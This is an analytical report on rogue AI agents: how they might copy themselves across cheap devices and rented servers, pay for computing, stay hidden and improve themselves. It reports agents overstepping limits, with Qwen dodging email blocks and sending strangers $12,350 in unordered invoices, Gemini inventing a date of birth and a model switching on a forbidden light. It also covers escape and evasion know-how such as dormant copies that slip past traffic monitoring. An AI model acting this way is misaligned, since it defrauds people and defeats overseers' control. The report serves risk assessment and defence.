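The first is the rate at which new working copies come online, excluding failed attempts and copies that start but cannot do the original's work. The second is the rate at which defenders take copies down.

The condition is equivalent to a reproduction number above one. If each copy produces 0.2 new ones a day and 10% of copies disappear each day, the average copy lasts ten days and leaves two successors. Even so, half of the lineages that start from a single copy would die out early by chance.

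Strictly, the second rate should include every way a copy can stop, including faults it fails to repair and owners who throw away old devices. Qu and colleagues include only takedowns. The omission makes little difference for an agent that copies itself quickly. If a population would double every four days without any removals, but its copies cannot repair anything and each stops at its first fault, after a week on average, the population would still double about every 23 days. Rapid copying can almost take the place of upkeep, as reinfection seems to have done for Mirai in its early months.

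A small, quiet lineage can survive without meeting this condition. The pair of copies described above never grows beyond two and replaces only the copies it loses, so over time its rates of replication and loss are equal. Chance will eventually end such a lineage, but that may take years. The replication rate needs to stay above the loss rate only if the agent is to become numerous.

The rates also change as the population grows. Early copies can take the easiest machines, so later ones have to look harder. Removal usually speeds up once the problem is large enough for companies to organise a response. A population that satisfies the condition in its first week may therefore stop growing well before it runs out of machines.

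### Anthropic's test on household devices

Cheap household devices, which hardly anyone maintains, are far more plentiful than servers with data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman used three separate experiments to investigate whether AI agents could spread across these devices.

In one hardware test, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No box had enough memory to hold Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they divided the model among all 15, with each box computing two of its layers. Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. A token is a short piece of text, usually less than a word. At that speed, an agent that needed a few hundred calls to the model for each new target, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, might take two or three days on each one. The researchers set up the system themselves.

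The second experiment tested whether a small model could get another model running on different types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types. 华尔街见闻 identifies the installer as Qwen3.5-9B and the model it installed as Llama 3.1-8B, and lists a Mac and a gaming graphics card among the hardware. A conventional worm's author has to prepare it for each type of machine, whereas Qwen could read an error message and try something else.

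In the third, an agent started on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. It had to find the others, get in, transfer the files and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2 reached every device in four trials and seven devices in a fifth. Smaller open-weight models could do individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

GLM-5.2 ran elsewhere and installed Llama 3.1-8B on the devices, so this was not strictly self-copying. The models on the eight devices worked but could not have continued the spread by themselves. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that the researchers treat the results as an upper bound because the devices needed no password, and quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

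Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 on the simplified test by the end of 2026, which would close one of these gaps. A small model that did so would still have to get into devices with passwords, and run well enough on the captured hardware to organise the next step from there. They write that small replicators "may be possible soon after", which leaves the date of an actual outbreak open.

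Saxton's own test, eight days after the study appeared, illustrates how hard it is to fit a competent agent onto one cheap device. Saxton put the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that was already controlling the lights in a house. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the 15 TV boxes. It passed six of eight checks, but it tried to switch on a garage light even though Saxton had told it to refuse requests about any device outside a list of three. The next larger version, with 4 billion parameters, needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory, and the computer had only 3 free.

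An agent on household devices therefore has to choose between a fast model that makes elementary mistakes and a better one spread over many boxes. The second option is harder to keep running. If each of the 15 boxes is switched on and connected 99% of the time, all 15 are available together only 86% of the time. At 95% each, this falls to 46%. People unplug TV boxes, move them and turn off the power at night. Unplugging any one box would make no difference to a large network as a whole, as 华尔街见闻 suggests, but the model using that box would stop until it found another with the same layers.

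### Cancelling a doubling time of days

Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to double in a matter of days but give no exact figure. If it doubled every four days, for example, and nobody interfered, a single copy would become a thousand in about 40 days and a million in about 80.

A population that doubles every four days grows at a continuous rate of about 17% a day, which is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by 4. If defenders remove copies at the same rate throughout the day, the population stays level. If they instead make a single sweep at the end of each day, they need to remove only 16%, because the sweep also covers the copies made that day.

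| Doubling time with no removals | Removal rate that stops growth | Average life of a copy at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 35% a day | 2.9 days |
| 4 days | 17% a day | 5.8 days |
| 7 days | 10% a day | 10 days |
| 14 days | 5% a day | 20 days |

Slow growth is much easier for defenders to contain. Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes, too fast for any cleaning programme to keep up. If a population doubles every four days, defenders can hold it steady by removing one copy in six each day.

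They would have to keep removing copies, though. Removing 90% of them once would set the population back by only 13 days. Removing 10% a day would slow growth to one doubling every nine or ten days. Removing 25% a day would halve the number of copies about every nine days, so an outbreak of 100,000 would take around five months to clear.

In the European trial against Mirai described earlier, cutting off internet customers with infected devices cleared 92% of infections within 14 days. That is equivalent to about 18% a day, just enough to cancel a four-day doubling time. The comparison is probably optimistic, because restarting a device removed Mirai, whereas an AI agent could arrange to start again with the device. The internet provider also has to find the infected customers first, and the population doubles for every four days this takes.

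However, finding them may be easier than with Mirai, because even a compressed model of a few billion parameters takes up several gigabytes. Stanciuc reports that providers could look for large files moving between devices that do not normally communicate, and quarantine the customers involved. A TV box sending several gigabytes to a stranger's TV box would be suspicious, although the volume alone would not be, since a family streaming films moves as much.

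Defenders can also reduce the number of new copies. 华尔街见闻 reports that the researchers advise pushing the reproduction number below one, and gives Britain's ban on weak default passwords as an example of a helpful measure. If better passwords halved the rate at which copies found new devices, the removal rate needed to stop growth in a population that had been doubling every four days would fall from 17% to about 9% a day. The ban applies to new products, though, and devices already in people's homes may stay there for years.

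The agents may also get better at copying themselves. In the experiment with notes, the installation success rate nearly doubled, from 45% to as much as 84%. If installation were the main limit on copying, the same improvement would cut a four-day doubling time to about two days, and defenders would have to remove nearly a third of all copies each day. Later copies would gain less once earlier ones had worked out how to install themselves on the common types of device.

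### Finding a quiet agent and stopping a numerous one

Traffic monitoring is much better at detecting an agent that multiplies than one that only lasts, because an agent that has installed its model need not send another large file until it moves. The best clues to a lasting agent may be electricity and cloud bills, along with accounts that nobody remembers opening. A company that regularly erases its servers and reinstalls them from saved copies would remove such an agent even without detecting it, provided the copies did not contain the agent.

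The harm a single agent can do depends mainly on where it is. Even one agent could read confidential records for months on a hospital's server or in a ministry's email system, but it could do very little on a TV box. Staying hidden also limits what it can do, because encrypting the hospital's files, for example, would reveal it.

An agent with many copies has to run on weak machines. Stanciuc gives the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes. If an AI worm took over a network of that size and used 15 boxes for each copy, it could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Together they would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end H100 chips, which a small company can rent. At the speed of the TV boxes in the experiment, the copies could still write more than 4 billion tokens a day, enough for about 20 million short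 scam messages, each written for a particular victim. The devices could also flood websites with traffic, which requires no AI model.

Such a network has no central off switch, but an outbreak can still end if defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear for long enough. They can measure their progress by counting infections. They have no such count when looking for a single hidden agent. One successful search would be enough, but even many failed searches would not prove that no agent was there.

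An agent could also combine the two approaches by spreading widely and then leaving some copies dormant. The dormant copies would send no large files, so the monitoring that had ended the outbreak would not detect them. Most would still fail over time. If 1,000 dormant copies each had one fault a week and a 95% chance of repairing it, about 70 would still be working after a year, even if they made no new copies.

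## Who pays for the computing: sponsors, earnings and theft

A dormant copy costs almost nothing, but a working agent needs a machine with suitable chips, and somebody has to pay for it. The payer may be a sponsor who knows what the agent is, customers who buy something from it, or the owner of a machine it has broken into. The ways defenders can stop the agent depend on who pays.

Investigators can trace a sponsor's payments, governments can impose sanctions, and other people can try to persuade the sponsor to stop supporting the agent. A sponsor who gives in can switch the agent off, but a determined one makes the agent harder to stop by restarting it, replacing closed accounts and repairing its faults.

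An agent that earns its own money has no sponsor to arrest, but it needs customers, a payment processor and a company that rents it machines. Any of these can refuse to deal with it, and many ask for proof of identity. It may survive losing a few customers, but if all of them pay through one processor, that processor can cut off its whole income.

An agent that runs on stolen computing, like the worm that Guan and colleagues built, pays nothing and has no identity checks to pass, but it depends on victims not noticing. If the victim owns the chips, the theft adds little to the victim's bills except the cost of electricity, though the victim's own programs may slow down. If the agent rents machines through a hijacked cloud account, the charges appear on the victim's next invoice. Because few servers have suitable chips, the agent may have trouble replacing the machines it loses.

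### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write their condition for self-funding as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over a chosen period, such as a day or a week. The other terms are its costs over the same period:

- C_inf is the cost of running the model, either as a supplier's charge for each token or as rent for chips.
- C_tool covers outside tools, such as a paid search service or a second model.
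- C_cloud covers servers and storage.
- C_tx covers transaction fees. Qu and colleagues mean fees on cryptocurrency payments, but card companies charge them too.
- C_retry is the money lost on failed attempts. If an attempt costs $5 and one in four succeeds, each finished job costs $20, of which $15 is C_retry.

An agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented server pays C_inf and most of C_cloud in a single bill, so that bill should be counted only once. Air and colleagues give ranges of typical rents for the models that copied themselves in their experiments. The daily and yearly costs below use the midpoint of each range.

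| Model | Chips | Rent per hour | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | $1–2 | $36 | $13,140 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | $5–8 | $156 | $56,940 |

Tools, fees and advertising are additional costs. The condition also concerns averages, so an agent that meets it could still run out of money in a bad week unless it had savings.

Qu and colleagues answer doubts that agents will ever earn enough to cover such costs by arguing that an agent only has to be profitable in a narrow line of work, or for some of the time. An agent can also lower its costs by running for fewer hours. Renting an A100 for two hours a day costs $3, which is much easier to earn than the $36 for a full day, but it leaves the agent only two hours a day in which to do anything, harmful or otherwise.

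### What a growing population has to earn

To multiply, a self-funding agent needs enough savings to set up another copy, which Qu and colleagues call a replication budget. Suppose each new copy starts with 30 days' rent in reserve, or $1,080 for one A100. If the population is to double in 30 days, every copy has to save $36 a day for its successor as well as paying its own rent. Faster doubling leaves less time to save:

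| Doubling time | Needed per copy per day, one A100 | Needed per copy per day, two H100s |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | $36 | $156 |
| 30 days | $72 | $312 |
| 10 days | $144 | $624 |
| 4 days | $306 | $1,326 |

A smaller reserve makes growth much cheaper. If a copy on an A100 gave each successor only one day's rent, it could support a four-day doubling time on $45 a day, but any successor would fail the first day it made no sales.

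After ten doublings there would be 1,024 copies, and their rent alone would be about $37,000 a day. Since they all run the same model, they would probably offer similar services and compete with one another for customers. Copies running on stolen computing would pay no rent, but each new copy would need another victim.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans, advertisements and data analysis, to a standard a paying client would accept. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest top score as 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a slightly higher figure, 16.1%.

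Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* does not measure profit, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The average project was worth $632.60. If Fable 5's successes were typical in value, it would earn about $100 for each project it attempted, and the researchers allowed it to spend up to $150 on each. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded half as often, at 8.3%. On the same assumption, it would earn about $53 per attempt, but its spending limit was $50, so the weaker model might come closer to covering its costs.

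Both estimates are uncertain. The limits were set high enough for most projects to finish below them, so actual costs were probably lower. But a few large projects raise the average value, and at the median value of $200, Fable 5 would earn only $32 per attempt.

A freelancer also has to find and keep clients, which the index leaves out. More than four in five of Fable 5's clients would receive work they could reasonably reject, and its ratings would soon suffer. It could avoid this by delivering only its good work, but it would have to identify that work first. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI system judge the results, the AI judge passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, more than twice as many as the human evaluators did.

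An agent might do better by choosing its jobs. Scale Labs found that early successes came mostly in a few areas, including sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. This supports Qu and colleagues' point about narrow lines of work. However, other agents could easily offer the same services and drive down prices.

The index has no scores for the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and neither met the group's standard for an employee.

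### Businesses run by agents

Agents make money quite reliably in simulations. GPT-6 Astra finished the simulated year in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of about $15,500. Even if all of that were real profit, it would be about $42 a day, enough to rent one A100 but not two H100s.

Agents have done much worse in trials with real customers. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent a working iPhone app, $350 and a computer for 24 hours. The agent gained five users and no revenue. The total loss was $447. Just under $100 of that came from the agent's cash, and the rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

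The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue except $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents spent about $360 on goods and services and $2,800 on running the models. Running the models cost about $133 a day for each agent, even though almost all of them chose to be inactive most of the time.

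Some of the agents tried hard to get around obstacles. When Qwen 3.8 reached the sending limit on its email account, it bought a subscription to another service, which soon blocked it as well. It then used the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices itself, to send strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices after people complained about its messages, so nobody knows how many recipients would have paid. In less than three days, the agent had drifted into fraud, as Qu and colleagues fear agents will. But the fraud was conspicuous, and an agent that depends on Stripe can lose its account.

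The largest recent trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and ran five businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000 and could not contact potential customers uninvited.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
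|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra lost the least money because it did the least, and it even turned away customers. Fable's results are better evidence of whether agents can earn a living. Its five businesses spent about $1,710 and brought in $698. Every sale in the trial came through Google ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At the human rate, Fable would have brought in about $1,640, nearly covering its spending, but its full loss would have been larger because these figures exclude the cost of running the models. Three days is also a short time for a new business to find customers, and many human founders would have lost money too.

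Shops run by agents have taken in more money without making a profit. Good Morning America reported that Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco had made $2,000 in sales after spending about $15,000 on stock, and that its lease cost around $7,500 a month. The company's café in Stockholm sold $5,700 worth of food and drink in about a month. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café had used more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget by then. The spending included setup costs, 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

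### How much the operators supplied

The agents in these trials also had help that an escaped agent would lack. Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs provided bank accounts and access to Stripe. Andon Labs also gave the San Francisco agent a company credit card and, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*, a budget of $100,000. The shop's two employees formally work for Andon Labs, Fortune (2026) reports, so the agent doesn't have to be a legal employer.

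Free help makes an agent look more self-sufficient than it is. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a better arrangement for its office vending machines, in which the company charges the agents a fee for ordering and restocking, so the help counts as a cost. But an agent can't buy a legal identity this way unless someone is willing to lend it theirs.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is a public log written by an AI agent with $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. A person set up the accounts because this involved "bank-side things an AI legally can't do". At the end of its second day, the business had sold nothing. The agent had also found another AI selling a similar product, and that AI's website still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

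An agent could lie about who it is. In Andon Labs' December trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a date of birth for a sign-up form, which Fable refused to do. A false date works when nobody checks it, but banks usually require a passport or similar document. The agent might instead pay someone to open the account. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. But the police could find the person who opened the account, and that person could keep the money.

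### Agents with cryptocurrency

An agent can use cryptocurrency without a bank account. Whoever holds the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it, and an agent can create a key instantly without showing identification. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that agents need such a system because even a company set up on their behalf would depend on human directors. Xu proposes markets in which chip owners advertise spare capacity and agents bid for it from their own wallets. Parts of this proposed system already exist. Qu and colleagues list OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, and some cloud computing providers among the services that accept cryptocurrency.

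A wallet lets an agent hold money, but the agent still has to get some. The best-known agent to have done so is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet, which the BBC called a crypto millionaire in a 2025 headline. Most such agents get their income from joke cryptocurrencies, which are worth something only while people want to buy them, so the income is more like donations from enthusiasts than wages. It may be large, but an agent can't count on it to pay for next month's computing.

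There is less evidence about other online income. Qu and colleagues cite several agents built to trade shares or cryptocurrencies, but give no profit figures. They also cite a LinkedIn post by a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day before costs, about $7 less than the daily rent of one A100.

Defenders would still have some control over an agent with a wallet. Qu and colleagues write that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the cryptocurrency's own rules, but they also suggest that courts should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds. Courts could do this if the money has to pass through a company that obeys court orders, such as an exchange or a cloud provider. The agent also has to keep its key on somebody's machine, and its owner may be able to copy the key and empty the wallet. Xu suggests specialised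 chips that prevent the machine's owner from reading such secrets, but an agent that relied on these chips would have fewer places to run.

### When someone simply pays

None of these trials shows an agent covering its full costs over a sustained period. That would be reassuring if agents became dangerous only once they could fund themselves. People who place the threshold there usually argue that a self-funding agent can keep running after its developer loses interest or disappears, and can grow beyond anyone's budget.

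A sponsor can pay for an agent's computing. Running a hundred copies, each on its own A100, costs about $1.3 million a year, which is a small sum for a government. Air and colleagues list reasons why state-linked groups or criminals might want such agents, including gathering intelligence, evading sanctions and keeping access to a network while its owners try to remove them. A state that wants intelligence doesn't need the agent to earn anything. The state can also protect the people who run the agent from foreign police, so an agent with a state sponsor may be much harder to stop than one that supports itself by selling products through Stripe.

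A criminal group is more sensitive to cost. It will probably stop paying if the agent earns less than it costs to run, so the break-even condition still matters, but the proceeds of crime count as revenue. The group can supply the bank accounts and false documents that the agents in the trials could not have obtained themselves.

An enthusiast may not care about profit. Renting one A100 costs $13,140 a year, which some people could afford to spend on a hobby. Air and colleagues note that the two smaller Qwen models can also run on high-end gaming cards. If such a card and its computer draw 0.6 kilowatts and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them continuously costs about $2.45 a day. An enthusiast who already owns the card could keep an agent running for years even if it earned nothing.

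A sponsor can fund an agent with a single payment. An agent that received $100,000, the budget of the San Francisco shop, could rent an A100 for more than seven and a half years at today's midpoint price without needing customers or further support from a sponsor. To cut off its computing, defenders would have to find its wallet or the company renting it the machine.

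## Whether an agent can raise its own capability, inside a laboratory or outside

A sponsor's money can keep an agent running for years, but newer systems will outperform it if it keeps its original model. It could try to improve itself, which would cost anywhere from a few dollars to hundreds of millions, depending on which part it tries to improve.

### What each route needs

| Route | What the agent needs | Rough cost |
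|---|---|---|
| Rewrite its scaffolding | Many calls to a model, and a test that scores each version | Up to tens of thousands of dollars |
| Fine-tune its weights | The weights, suitable examples and a chip or two | Tens of dollars for a small job |
| Find a better training method | Many experiments, some of them large | Hundreds of dollars for a small project, far more at a laboratory's scale |
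| Train a new model from scratch | A large cluster of chips | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model |

The costs of fine-tuning and of a new model follow from a common rule of thumb, that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 million tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^19 operations. An H100 chip working at 40% of its rated speed could do that in 11 hours, for about $37 in rent. (The agent would have to use a method that trains only a small set of added weights, because training all of them needs far more memory than one chip has.)

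Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. One H100 would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations, and renting enough H100s to train a new model with that much compute within months would cost about $225 million.

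Companies can also improve a model a great deal without repeating its pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were also close in pretraining but scored 127 and 149. Lorica credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). An agent outside a laboratory could in principle use reinforcement learning on a downloaded model that is already pretrained. It would need many problems whose answers it can check and enough chips to attempt them repeatedly.

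Better methods reduce the computing needed for every later training run. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used a model to filter training text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text reached 64% on a broad knowledge test, with 40% less computing than the previous best approach. Yang and colleagues reserve the term "self-improvement" for a process that runs without continuous human supervision and in which each round builds on the last. Much of the evidence below meets only one of these two conditions.

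### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI published in 2025, is the best-known test of the cheapest route. It began with one simple coding agent and kept an archive of working versions. In each round, a version from the archive changed its own code, and the new version was tested on programming tasks. The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying model did not change. A single run cost about $22,000.

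There is some evidence that earlier improvements helped the agent make later ones. Scores rose less when the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, so the later versions had apparently become better at improving agents as well as at programming. But people still chose the tests, as they did for the machine's successor, Hyperagents.

Changing the model has achieved more than changing the code around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the similar agent whose score rose from 17% to 53% both ended up solving about half of their SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic reports that models have since solved nearly all of SWE-bench.

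### How much of the research AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

In a more controlled test, each new model tries to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The original program left a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run would not speed up 52 times, but the comparison between models is fair.

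Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

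Choosing what to do next is still harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then asked models to suggest a next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Faster engineering speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other research work, computing for experiments and larger training runs. More recent evidence points to a bigger effect. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought concludes from METR's report on its October 2026 examination of Anthropic's research that extra AI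 labour has already made progress about twice as fast (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

### Research taste on a single chip

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure how well models design experiments and learn from the results, separately from how well they write code. The model being tested proposes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. Each run can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. The eight tasks include selecting training text and making a model resistant to hostile prompts.

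The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits, and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as these attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on a typical task it would reach a given result in less than half the time. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

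This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The models' final scores, regardless of how long the models took to reach them, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models therefore reach a good answer much sooner, but their best answers are improving no faster than before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs for originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for invention, or most progress may come from combining known methods well.

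The tasks were easier than real research in one important way, because the models could see a reliable score after each attempt. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. *TasteVal* is good evidence that models can do a part of research that people had thought especially human, but no model in the study used what it found to build a better AI researcher.

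### Whether the loop would speed up

Improvement can feed on itself only if a better model does more research, the extra research speeds up discovery, and the discoveries produce a better model. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than it once seemed. The second is less certain, since researchers who produce ideas faster may have to wait for chips to test them on.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains a common way to estimate the strength of the loop:

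*r* = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing. If *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. Once AI does all the research, each round of progress comes sooner than the last, even with no new chips. If *r* is below 1, each round takes longer and progress gradually stalls.

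Past data may make *r* look too high. Some methods help more as training runs grow, and companies have enlarged their training runs while improving their methods. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would miss part of that gain. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, before their computing has grown much.

Jaffe and Sherburn apply their results to an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself if each extra point on a capability index raises research effort by more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated an increase of about 9%, below that threshold. Adding the gains from better experiments would raise the figure above the threshold under most of their assumptions, provided that AI directs every experiment and companies spend nothing on human researchers. If a third of the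 research budget still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and only if experiments took no more than about 30% of spending.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that errors in predicting text across 13 OpenAI models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. One would expect this acceleration if AI were speeding up its own development, but larger training runs or a few good human ideas could also produce it.

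Kaplan thinks that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, but calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, since a better algorithm reduces the computing needed for the final training run, but finding it may take thousands of experiments.

### What an agent could do with a few machines

An agent outside a laboratory could afford research on the scale of *TasteVal*. With the $100,000 gift from the earlier example, it could pay for about 350 runs like those of Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 runs on Anthropic's servers, so the agent would need an account that Anthropic could close. An agent that carries its own weights would have to do the research with an open-weight model.

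An agent could certainly improve its scaffolding. It could also fine-tune itself for particular jobs, as Irregular's agent did when it retrained a shared model. Either change could make it better at earning money or breaking into machines. A broad rise in ability would be harder, partly because the agent needs a way to tell whether it has improved. Good judgement is harder to score than success at self-copying, and an agent that graded its own judgement could reinforce its mistakes.

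Small machines also limit what an agent can learn about training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. In very small training runs of about 10^15 operations, switching to the Transformer was equivalent to having about six times as much computing. The gain rose to 28 times at 10^17 operations, and was probably about 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 work. An agent limited to tiny experiments might have dismissed such a method, or found it and been unable to get most of the benefit.

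An agent with ten H100s could not come close to training a new frontier model. In a month, those chips perform about 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the 10^26 needed for such a model. Even if algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold every year, closing the gap would take about five years, and the laboratories would benefit from the same progress.

A rich sponsor could change this. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories together have less than half of the world's AI computing, so other large clusters exist. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) worries that, if Kaplan's figure is right, powerful training could be done on clusters that no international agreement would monitor. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. A government could find $225 million, but it would then be running its own AI laboratory,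 and the agent would no longer be improving itself on a few stolen machines.

### The cost of standing still

If an agent and its copies keep using the methods they started with, they fall behind as software improves. Epoch AI describes better software as a reduction in the computing needed to reach a given capability, so their lag can be measured in computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale to measure the speed of AI progress, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, old methods need 6^*t* times as much computing as current ones after *t* years, or about 2.4 times as much after six months.

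A fleet that makes no progress for half a year thus needs about 2.4 times as much training compute as a current system to get the same result. The figure would be 1.7 if efficiency rose threefold a year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold annual gains inside companies, which would raise it to 3.2.

This understates the problem for most fleets, because it assumes that they can train a new model. If they cannot, more machines only let them run more copies of the old one. The laboratories are also adding chips, so their lead grows faster than it would from better methods alone.

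### Downloading a better model

The agent can keep up with far fewer resources by relying on other people's research. It can download a newer open-weight model, start it with the old agent's notes and scaffolding, and check that the system still works. This takes perhaps an hour or two and requires no training.

The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the lag in cybersecurity, which matters more to an agent that breaks into machines, was six to seven months.

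The table is based on the assumption that the agent starts with a model three months behind. At sixfold a year, that lag is equivalent to having about 1.6 times less computing for training.

| Time since its last upgrade | Training computing it would need to match a current closed model |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 times as much |
| 6 months | 3.8 times |
| 1 year | 9.4 times |
| 2 years | 56 times |

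Each time the agent upgrades to the best open-weight model, it returns to the first row. How far its capability lags behind the laboratories' therefore depends on how quickly other companies publish good models, even if the agent is poor at research.

The agent still needs machines that can run the new model. A model with 500 billion parameters would fill the memory of 13 H100s, which together cost about $1,000 a day to rent. An agent on a single A100, at $36 a day, has to wait until a small model reaches the same level. It may not have to wait long if small models improve as fast as Zhou and Freeman expect.

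An upgrade can also go wrong. The agent loses anything it added to its old weights by fine-tuning, because the added weights fit only the model they were trained for. The new model may also refuse to continue the old one's work, just as Qwen often refused to copy itself. And because the agent depends on developers for new models, its progress would slow if they stopped releasing their best weights or released them a year later.

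### Growth without spread, and with it

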